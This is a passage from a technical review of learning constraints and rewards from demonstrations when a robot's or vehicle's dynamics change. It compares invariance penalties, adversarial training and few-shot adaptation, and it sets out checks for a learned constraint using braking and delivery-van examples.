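The evidence from demonstrations is mixed. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, added the IRM penalty to four methods that copy an expert's actions from recordings alone. On simulated control tasks, the penalty generally did not improve performance and made training less stable. They also used hospital records to predict when doctors put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. They added an artificial variable that agreed with the doctors' decision 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments and 80% of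 the time in the test. The penalty raised one method's accuracy from 78.3% to 79.1% but lowered the accuracy of the other three, in one case from 79.4% to 76.6%.

Their own method reached 85.5%. Like the second algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, it trains a classifier to predict the environment and discourages features that help the classifier do so. It also learns how the shared and environment-specific features change over time, and keeps the two sets statistically independent. But it assumes that the features relevant to the expert's decisions change in the same way in every environment, and that only irrelevant variables may have different dynamics. It therefore doesn't cover a car whose brakes work less well on ice.

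The penalty may have improved the results of Ovinnikov and colleagues for a reason unrelated to causes. The IRL algorithms they used train a classifier to separate the expert from the agent, and the penalty restrains this classifier. That could help because an overconfident classifier gives the agent little guidance. In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) had already found large improvements when they used the penalty to imitate experts without changing the environment. On Ant, one version raised the reward from 2,163 to 4,291, while an existing penalty that also restrains the classifier reached 3,292. In a simpler navigation task, the best of four penalty strengths beat ordinary training in seven of eight comparisons, but the best strength varied between comparisons.

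More recent work tries to separate the useful features from the rest without comparing environments. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the reward models that developers use to train language models towards answers people prefer. Such a model may learn to favour long or flattering answers. The researchers split its internal representation into two parts, predicted the reward from only one, and trained the other to contain no information about the reward. To test the method, they put the words "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When these words no longer indicated the better answer, a standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points, while theirs fell by 1.7.

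This method needs no environment labels, which would be convenient for unsorted demonstrations. However, a misleading feature that always accompanied the preferred answer would predict the reward perfectly, and nothing in the training would keep it out of the part the model uses. A braking margin is such a feature, since it accompanies all safe driving in the source environment.

### Training against an opponent

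Suppose a designer knows that the dynamics will be wrong but not how. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) prepares for this by adding an opponent to the training of a learned reward. At every step, the opponent takes control of the agent with probability $1 - \alpha$ and makes the worst possible move. If the agent would have chosen action $a$ and the opponent chooses $o$, the next state follows

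$$p_\alpha(s' \mid s, a, o) = \alpha\, p(s' \mid s, a) + (1 - \alpha)\, p(s' \mid s, o).$$

Training alternates between improving the two policies and updating the reward. Only the agent's own policy is used after training. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) uses the same idea for a learner that sees the expert's states but not the actions, and can train only in an imperfect simulator.

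*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) extends the approach to constraints. It shows that a difference between the training and deployment environments can make an inferred constraint unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Its algorithm, AR-ICRL, alternates between training a policy against an opponent that represents errors in the dynamics and adjusting the constraint so that the learned behaviour matches the demonstrations. It can model an expert who always takes the best action or one who takes better actions more often. Experiments in discrete and continuous environments support the use of robust constraints. The method is the most direct attempt to train a constraint for wrong dynamics, and Liu and colleagues list it under robust optimisation in their survey.

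The braking example helps to show what the opponent's strength means. Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, and the worst the opponent can do is release the brake. Over many short steps, the car then brakes at $8\alpha$ on average:

- An opponent in control 20% of the time leaves 6.4 m/s², and the car needs about 31 m to stop from 20 m/s.
- At 50%, the car brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 50 m, as on a wet road.
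- At 75%, it brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 100 m, as on ice.

A policy trained against the 20% opponent would therefore crash on ice. Training against the 75% opponent prevents this, but the car then keeps 100 m from the wall even on a dry road, where 25 m would be enough. If its task includes passing a gate 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, it will fail even on a dry road, where it could pass the gate safely.

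*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) says such over-conservatism can result from the approximate opponents that existing methods rely on, and proposes a formulation that makes the trade-off between robustness and performance explicit. A better opponent can avoid unnecessary caution, but a policy that prepares for icy roads will still give up some performance on dry ones.

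A hard constraint also doesn't work well with a random opponent. The opponent could take control at every step until the car reaches the wall, however unlikely that is. No distance from the wall completely rules out a crash, so the designer has to accept a soft constraint.

The opponent is also limited to moves that the vehicle itself could make. It can imitate weak brakes by releasing them, but it can't imitate a crosswind that pushes a car sideways, because no combination of steering and braking does that. Reachability analysis is more flexible because its disturbances can push the vehicle in any direction the designer specifies.

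Another worst-case approach is to train on several environments and minimise the error in whichever is currently hardest. Ovinnikov and colleagues point out that this can concentrate training on one unusual group of demonstrations, which may have little to do with the task. The approach also protects only against mixtures of the training environments, so training on dry and wet roads prepares a learner for a road with patches of both, but not for ice.

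Designers who know the failure set can keep this caution out of the constraint. They can store the wall as the constraint and give the planner the range of braking strengths to prepare for. When the car detects a dry road, the planner can narrow that range and let the car drive closer to the wall. If the constraint forbids everything within 100 m, the planner cannot determine which part of that distance was only a precaution.

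### Adjusting to the target with a few demonstrations

Sometimes a learner can wait to observe the new environment. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) studies how much the learner needs to observe there when it transfers a reward. In its setting, robots vary in both dynamics and goals. The learner has complete demonstrations for some combinations and must handle a new one whose dynamics and goal it has seen only separately.

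ConTraIRL trains two networks. One produces similar outputs for expert states that share dynamics, whatever the goal, and the other does the same for states that share a goal. Both compare only states from the same phase of a task, such as standing, walking or running. The reward is high when both networks produce similar outputs for the agent's states and the expert's. The learner also receives a sample of expert states from the target, normally 20% of one trajectory.

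On four simulated robots, policies trained on ConTraIRL's reward earned 93% to 97% of the expert's reward, compared with 50% to 57% for an earlier method with one shared representation and 88% to 92% for two other methods. When only the dynamics changed, ConTraIRL earned 97% on all four robots, and the method with one shared representation earned 96% to 98%. ConTraIRL's extra structure therefore seems unnecessary for a transfer that keeps the same goal.

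The sample from the target made a much larger difference. On the half-cheetah, ConTraIRL earned 95% of the expert's reward with 20% of the target trajectory, 53% with half as many states, and 27% with a quarter as many. Without any target states, it earned 4%, and none of the alternatives earned more than 6%. The learner had already seen both the dynamics and the goal, but what it had learned did not transfer to the new combination without some target data. These experiments also provide labels for the dynamics, the goal and the phase, which a designer would otherwise have to supply or infer.

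Meta-learning can reduce how much of such guidance is needed. It trains on many related tasks to find a starting point that needs only a small adjustment for each new one. *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) applies this to ICRL by learning starting points for both the reward and the constraint, then adapting them to a new task from a few demonstrations. Bica and colleagues note that meta-learning for imitation still needs at least one expert trajectory from the new task.

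The value of a new demonstration depends on whether the old constraint is too strict or too loose. Suppose a constraint learned on ice forbids being within 100 m of the wall at 20 m/s. A single recording of a car braking from that speed as hard as it can on a dry road, starting 25 m from the wall, proves that this is too strict. If the learner can also assume that being slower or further away is never more dangerous, it can infer that every state outside the dry road's braking distance is safe, up to 20 m/s. A planner could not have made this correction by looking ahead.

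A recording of a cautious driver provides less information. If the driver brakes at half strength, the car has to start braking 50 m from the wall, and the recording doesn't show whether states closer to the wall are safe. The recording must also continue until the car has stopped.

A rule that is too loose is much harder to correct. Careful drivers on ice stay more than 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so their recordings don't show what happens at 40 m. The learner has to infer the danger from the absence of recordings, but a few demonstrations also leave many places unvisited for reasons other than danger. Measuring the brakes is a better use of the time. One hard stop on an empty stretch of ice shows that $b = 2$, and the planner can then calculate the safe distances without an expert.

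### Which response fits which change

The table uses the braking example for a rough comparison of distances at 20 m/s. It assumes that the source recordings come from careful drivers and that the car's planner uses the target dynamics and plans ahead until the car has stopped. The policy trained against an opponent is already cautious.

| Training | Dry road | Wet road | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance penalty on all three surfaces, at best | 25 m | 50 m | 100 m |
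| Policy trained against an opponent as bad as ice | 100 m | 100 m | 100 m |
| Rule learned on ice, unchanged | 100 m | 100 m | 100 m |
| Rule learned on ice, then one gentle stop on a dry road | 50 m | 50 m | 100 m |
| Rule learned on ice, then one full stop on a dry road | 25 m | 50 m | 100 m |

The invariance penalty looks best here only because one of its source surfaces is as good as the best target surface, and because the planner restores the caution that the penalty removed. In a car that checks only the next state, the same rule would cause a crash on a wet road or ice. The penalty also has the least evidence, since nobody has tested it on a constraint. It makes most sense when the designer has recordings from many environments and suspects that the learner is relying on a shortcut, such as the brake light.

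Training against an opponent suits agents that can't identify the dynamics in time, such as a delivery robot that may find black ice around any corner. The designer has to decide how bad the dynamics could be, and whether the task is still worth doing with the caution that requires.

If there is only one target environment and someone can operate there safely, making new recordings is usually the easiest way to fix a rule that is too strict. A designer who doesn't know whether the rule is too strict or too loose can start with a strict one and relax it as drivers show that particular states are safe. Starting with a loose rule is riskier, because the first sign that it is too loose may be a crash.

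## Check the constraint in the new environment before relying on it

Four checks can reveal many of the ways a learned constraint could fail in the target environment, whichever method the designer used to learn it. It makes sense to start by editing features and then comparing constraints, which need only the source environments. The other two checks, testing whether the task is still possible and then retraining a policy, also need a model of the target.

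### Edit one feature at a time

The quickest check is to change one feature in each of a few hundred recorded states and see whether the constraint still permits each state. This takes seconds because it requires no training.

Suppose a car is 10 m from the wall, moving at 5 m/s, and can easily stop in time. If switching off the brake light makes the state forbidden, the constraint is spurious. If raising the speed to 20 m/s makes it forbidden, the constraint contains either a braking distance or a genuine speed limit, and the designer has to find out which. No change can also be a bad sign. Raising the speed from 20 to 60 km/h beside the school should make the state forbidden, and if it doesn't, the constraint is missing the speed limit.

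The designer should also look at the network's raw output. Suppose states with a cost above 0.6 are forbidden. If the brake light raises a state's cost from 0.2 to 0.55, the state is still permitted, but the constraint depends on the light.

Editing one feature alone can produce a state that never occurs, such as a car moving at 20 m/s with stationary wheels, and the network's output for that state is unreliable. Features that always vary together therefore have to be edited together. Editing also can't reveal that the constraint is missing an input, such as grip, because only existing inputs can be edited.

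### Compare constraints learned under different dynamics

Before intersecting the constraints learned under each source dynamics, as Qadri and colleagues propose, the designer can map the states on which they disagree.

Some disagreement is due to chance. To measure it, the designer can split the recordings from each surface in half and learn a constraint from each half. Say the two dry-road constraints disagree on 3% of states and the two ice constraints on 4%. If a dry-road constraint and an ice constraint disagree on 15%, most of the difference probably comes from the surface. If instead two constraints from the same surface disagree on 12%, there are too few recordings for a useful comparison.

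If a car can't recover from a state on a dry road, it can't recover from it on ice either, so the ice constraint should forbid everything the dry-road constraint does, and more. If only the dry-road constraint forbids a state, that suggests a gap in the dry-road recordings or a habit of the dry-road drivers.

This check requires at least two full training runs per surface, and it can't detect a margin that all the source environments share, such as the last 25 m before the wall in the braking example.

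### Test whether the task is still possible

The simplest way to detect a constraint that blocks every route is to count how many demonstration states it permits. It should permit nearly all of them.

The designer can mark the forbidden states on a map of the target environment and search for a permitted route to the goal. A search that ignores momentum can prove that the task is impossible, provided it blocks only the positions that the constraint forbids at every speed. If a freely moving point can't reach the goal under those conditions, a vehicle can't either. If the search does find a route, the task may still be impossible, because the vehicle may be unable to follow it. In small problems, a planner that uses the target dynamics can determine whether the vehicle can reach the goal without violating the constraint. In larger ones, the designer has to train a policy, and a failed training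 run doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

Running the same search without the constraint can help show whether the constraint is causing a failure. If the van can't climb an icy hill even without the constraint, the constraint is not the reason it fails.

### Retrain a policy and score safety and reward together

The most informative check is to train a new policy under the learned constraint in a simulation of the target, then measure its task reward and how often it violates the true constraint. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) studied a related problem, in which an agent trains in one environment and has to satisfy constraints in a perturbed version of it. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had yet investigated how such a change affects an agent's ability to satisfy constraints. When the constraint is learned,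 it can be wrong as well as the policy, and retraining the policy in the target helps to isolate faults in the constraint.

The designer should change the dynamics and the reward in separate runs, unlike in Yue and colleagues' main experiments, to tell which change causes any violations. A final run with both changes can then show whether they interact.

Each environment also needs a reference policy trained the same way with the true constraint. In a maze test by Zhang, Chou and Chiu, a planner given the true forbidden region still spent up to 6% of its time steps inside it, because the controller cut across corners. Without the reference policy, a designer would blame the learned constraint for such violations.

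The numbers in this example are invented. A designer has learned four constraints for a delivery van from careful drivers on calm days. The new van brakes twice as hard, its brake light comes on only under hard braking, and its route has strong crosswinds. The new reward is higher for deliveries to doors beside walls. Each cell gives the share of trips with a true violation, followed by the reward as a percentage of the reference policy's reward in that environment.

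| Constraint used in training | Source environment | New dynamics only | New reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31%, 118 | 35%, 121 | 44%, 135 |
| A | 0%, 99 | 0%, 97 | 0%, 98 |
| B | 0%, 98 | 9%, 103 | 0%, 99 |
| C | 0%, 99 | 0%, 71 | 0%, 98 |
| D | 0%, 97 | 8%, 66 | 5%, 82 |

All four constraints look equally good in the source environment, but only A works in the others.

B leads to violations because it doesn't forbid entering the ditch beside the road. On calm days, no driver came near the ditch, but the crosswind now blows the van into it on some trips. The reward is slightly above 100 because the van, unlike the reference policy, doesn't slow down for the wind.

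C leads to no violations but a low reward, so it is over-conservative. It includes the old van's braking distance. This barely lowers the reward when only the reward function changes, because the old van needs that distance anyway.

D leads to both violations and a low reward, which is typical of a spurious constraint. It forbids being near a wall with the brake light off, so the new van wastes time braking hard beside every wall. Yet D permits the van to hit a wall as long as the light is on.

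A constraint that combines two ordinary faults, such as B's missing ditch and C's braking distance, can also get both bad scores. Editing the brake light would distinguish it from D. The designer should also look at where the violations happen, since a cluster beside the ditch is easier to interpret than an average.

The scores can only be as good as the simulator. If it has no ditch, B passes.

### How many trials a clean result needs

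Suppose every trip has the same probability $p$ of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in $n$ trips is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence is therefore

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trips without a violation, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 trips a day would have about 100 violations a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 trips without a violation.

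Only whole trips count as independent trials, because a van that is in a ditch at one time step will probably still be there at the next. This matters when comparing published results. For one robot, Zhang, Chou and Chiu report an average of 2.8 violating steps per 1,000-step episode, which could come from a brief violation in every episode or a long one in a few.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If the designer spreads 300 trips evenly over ten wind strengths, each strength gets 30, and the rate in the strongest wind could still be almost 10%. Similarly, 300 trips with one policy provide no limit for the next policy trained under the same constraint.

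### What a confidence level covers

Some ICRL methods attach a confidence level to the constraint, but this may not replace these checks. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the user choose a level, such as 90%. Their algorithm is designed to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

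A neural network compares each new trajectory with all the demonstrations and produces a Beta distribution over the probability that the trajectory is safe. Earlier methods used the mean of such a distribution. This method uses a value that the true probability exceeds with a chosen confidence, which for 90% confidence is the 10% quantile. For example, a Beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1 has a mean of 0.90 and a 10% quantile of 0.77. With ten times as much evidence (parameters 90 and 10), the mean is the same but the quantile rises to 0.86.

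More demonstrations can therefore loosen the constraint without lowering the confidence. If the policy earns too little reward under the constraint, the designer may need more of them. On a simulated walker at 80% confidence, the reward rose as the number of demonstrations grew from 100 to 300, and the final violation rate was below 20% each time. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both the violations and the reward.

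The researchers treat a violation rate below 30% as consistent with 70% confidence, but these are different quantities. Even if a constraint is strict enough, a policy can violate it because of noise or imperfect training, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee a violation-free policy.

The confidence level accounts for scarce data but not for new dynamics. Thousands of recordings on a dry road could make it almost certain that keeping 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s is strict enough on that road, but the car would still need 100 m on ice. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues repeat the claim that a learned constraint still prevents a behaviour in other environments, but they tested their policies only in the environments where they had trained them.

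Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also account for randomness in the dynamics by limiting the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the average over all outcomes. If 10% of trips cost 1 and the rest cost nothing, the average over all trips is 0.1, but the average over the worst quarter is 0.4. To make up for scarce data, they generate extra trajectories that resemble the recorded ones.

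This measure, the conditional value at risk, has a definition that shows how much protection it gives against new dynamics:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \sup_{\zeta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\zeta(\tau)\, C(\tau)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \leq \zeta(\tau) \leq \frac{1}{\alpha}, \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}[\zeta(\tau)] = 1$$

Here $C(\tau)$ is the total cost of trajectory $\tau$, and the weights $\zeta$ make some trajectories count more than others. For a fixed policy, changing the dynamics also makes some trajectories more probable and others less. So if $\alpha$ is 0.25, a policy that satisfies the limit will keep its expected cost within that limit under any dynamics that make no trajectory more than four times as probable as before.

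That is a narrow range. If the chance of a random move rises from 5% to 10%, a ten-step path with three random moves becomes about 5.5 times as probable. The guarantee does not cover a skid that could never happen on a dry road. It also concerns the learned cost, which may be wrong.

Xu and Liu tested their method on three grids where, 1% of the time, a random action replaced the one the agent chose. Their method's violation rates were 13%, 9% and 34%, compared with 33%, 19% and 45% for the best other method on each grid. But they learned and tested each constraint at the same noise level, so the results don't show whether a constraint learned at one level works at another.

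### Learning from safe data with a learned model

ICRL usually needs violations from somewhere, either from the learner's own early policies or from a dataset of unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* introduces CF-KKT, which learns a constraint from safe demonstrations alone:

1. Train a neural network $\hat{f}$ on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
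2. Look for places where the expert gave up reward for no reason that the dynamics can explain.
3. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, add random noise to the actions in 64 different ways, and use $\hat{f}$ to predict where each version leads. These predicted paths are the counterfactuals.
4. Keep the paths that would have earned more than the expert's, including an estimate of the reward after the 24 steps, and train the constraint to give them a high cost.

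Step 2 uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which under suitable assumptions hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. With states $x_t$, actions $u_t$, reward $r$ and constraint $c$, they involve the function

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left[-r(x_t, u_t) + \lambda_t\, c(x_t, u_t)\right] + \sum_t \nu_t^\top \left(x_{t+1} - \hat{f}(x_t, u_t)\right).$$

On the expert's path, the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ is zero, $c$ is never positive, $\lambda_t$ is never negative, and the product of $\lambda_t$ and $c$ is zero at every step. Suppose a driver who is rewarded for speed slows down on an open road. If the dynamics can't explain the slowdown, $\lambda_t$ must be positive, so $c$ is zero and the driver is at the edge of the permitted region.

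The multipliers $\nu_t$ link each step to the next, so a learner can trace early braking to a wall further ahead. A simpler version of CF-KKT, for constraints whose formula is known, keeps this link, but the version that learns the constraint with a neural network drops it and treats each step separately. When the researchers kept the link in the neural-network version, training broke down on two robots and the reward collapsed on the others. Dropping it removes one way of distinguishing a wall from the distance needed to brake before it.

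The researchers prove that every path kept in step 4 breaks the true constraint if the expert is optimal and the predictions and reward estimates are exact. Step 4 then doesn't keep a path that merely ends in a hopeless state, because the exact value of such a state is minus infinity. In practice, the value is estimated from states the expert visited, so the estimate may be far too high for a car doing 20 m/s at 15 m from a wall. The learner may then forbid that state too.

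The source dynamics can also affect the learned constraint because training raises the average cost along the whole path, including the steps before the violation. At least 92% of the kept paths contained a true violation. But on the half-cheetah, none violated the constraint at the first step, while 83% did at the last. The states in between depend on how quickly the robot moves.

For constraints with a known formula, the paper also analyses how errors in $\hat{f}$ shift the result. Let $\hat{\psi}$ be the weights of the learned model, $\psi$ slightly different weights, and $z$ the recovered constraint together with its multipliers. If $F(z, \psi) = 0$ expresses the conditions that the solution has to satisfy, then

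$$\|z(\psi) - z(\hat{\psi})\| \leq \left\|(\nabla_z F)^{-1} \nabla_\psi F\right\| \cdot \|\psi - \hat{\psi}\| + O\!\left(\|\psi - \hat{\psi}\|^2\right).$$

If the first factor is 3, changing the weights by 0.01 shifts the recovered constraint by at most about 0.03. This holds only for small changes, and the theorem doesn't specify how small. The theorem also concerns errors in the model of the *source* environment. Replacing $\hat{f}$ with a model of ice would not produce the right constraint for ice, because the demonstrations show what was best on a dry road.

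In tests on five simulated robots, CF-KKT learned from 50,000 demonstrated steps. The main alternative, ICSDICE, also received 200,000 steps from other policies that might have violated the constraint. CF-KKT reduced the average number of violating steps on every robot, by between 35% and 97%. However, the researchers used the larger dataset to train the final policies for both methods, so CF-KKT avoided unsafe data only while learning the constraint.

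The researchers also tried the counterfactuals without the KKT conditions. The resulting constraint forbade every transition in the larger dataset. The table gives the average number of violating steps in 1,000, followed by the reward:

| Robot and true constraint | Counterfactuals only | Full CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 16.6, 246 | 2.8, 1,130 |
| Ant, joint movement | 163.4, 276 | 15.3, 2,449 |
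| Hopper, foot angle | 2.1, 112 | 17.6, 454 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 0.0, −3 | 54.3, 2,338 |
| Walker, speed | 0.0, −6 | 74.3, 410 |

The half-cheetah and the walker were perfectly safe but achieved nothing. The two ants had violations and low rewards, probably because the constraint had left their policies no data to learn from, so their behaviour was arbitrary, rather than because the constraint was spurious. The designer should rule out such a training failure before interpreting the scores.

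A standard accuracy measure would not have shown that the constraint learned without the KKT conditions put the boundary in the wrong place. On average, this constraint was slightly better than full CF-KKT at giving violating states a higher cost than safe ones, scoring 0.778 compared with 0.749.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu used the same dynamics for learning and testing, so they didn't test whether any of these constraints transfer. But one training run took only 5 to 10 minutes, so it would be quick to learn and compare constraints from several source environments.

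### What recent benchmarks change

Other recent tests also tend to keep the dynamics the same. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) tested a method called SafeQIL on four simulated robot tasks with hazards, without changing the dynamics between training and testing. A person used a keyboard to record 40 safe demonstrations of each task. The researchers ran each trained agent for 40 episodes, repeated this with three random seeds, and reported both reward and safety cost.

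SafeQIL estimates the value of each action, and in states that look unlike the demonstrations it replaces the task reward with a penalty. It doesn't produce a constraint that could be transferred separately. The agent would have to relearn its value estimates under new dynamics, as with other value functions.

In a task where a car has to press buttons, an agent without constraints had a safety cost of 299 and a reward of 19.5. VICRL, an earlier ICRL method, reduced the cost to 35, but the reward fell to −14.1. SafeQIL had a cost of 70 and a reward of −3.8. The human demonstrator had a cost of 0 and a reward of 14.1.

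In a navigation task, VICRL and one version of ICRL had costs of about 63. The same underlying learning algorithm had costs of 57 to 61 without a constraint, so the learned constraints made almost no difference. Designers should check whether a learned constraint has an effect in the source environment before blaming a failure on new dynamics.

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) infers the physical limits of one robot that carries an object with another, then changes the environment by changing the task and the helper. The first robot's limits stay the same, so the test doesn't show what happens when its motors become weaker. Cho and colleagues learned a constraint on stable contact in simulation and used it with a real robot in new environments. Real contact rarely behaves exactly as simulated, so their study is closer to a test of new dynamics, but it was qualitative.

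These benchmarks could include such a test with little extra effort. The altered robots that Ovinnikov and colleagues used to test learned rewards would also work for testing learned constraints.

### Use, recompute, relearn or reject

The designer should set the highest acceptable violation rate and the lowest acceptable reward before running the checks. Otherwise they may be tempted to adjust the limits to fit the results.

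| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Only relevant edits matter, the violation rate is low enough, and the reward is close to the reference | Use the constraint |
| The policy is safe but earns too little when only the dynamics change, and the constraints from less capable vehicles forbid more | Recompute the forbidden region for the target |
| There are true violations, an irrelevant feature matters, or constraints from the same surface disagree widely | Relearn the constraint |
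| The task stays impossible after these repairs, or nobody can say what counts as a violation | Reject the constraint |

The designer can use constraint A only if wind and braking strength stay within the tested range and the van plans ahead as the retrained policy does. If the van will check only the next state, the designer has to test that system separately.

Constraint C needs recomputing from the failure set, using the new van's dynamics. More demonstrations in the old van would not help.

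B and D need relearning, but from different recordings. For B, someone has to drive carefully past the ditch in a crosswind. For D, the simplest remedy is to remove the brake light from the inputs and relearn the constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* can reduce the number of recordings by requesting them where the constraint is most uncertain, and it has worked on real hardware. Villin and colleagues choose which dynamics to record under, but they do so to learn rewards. For a constraint, a reasonable starting point is to record under the dynamics where the existing constraints differ most, and then repeat the checks.

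If the designer knows where the walls and ditches are, a hand-written rule and a measured braking distance may be enough to replace a rejected learned constraint on the van. If the designer doesn't know, a person should keep driving.
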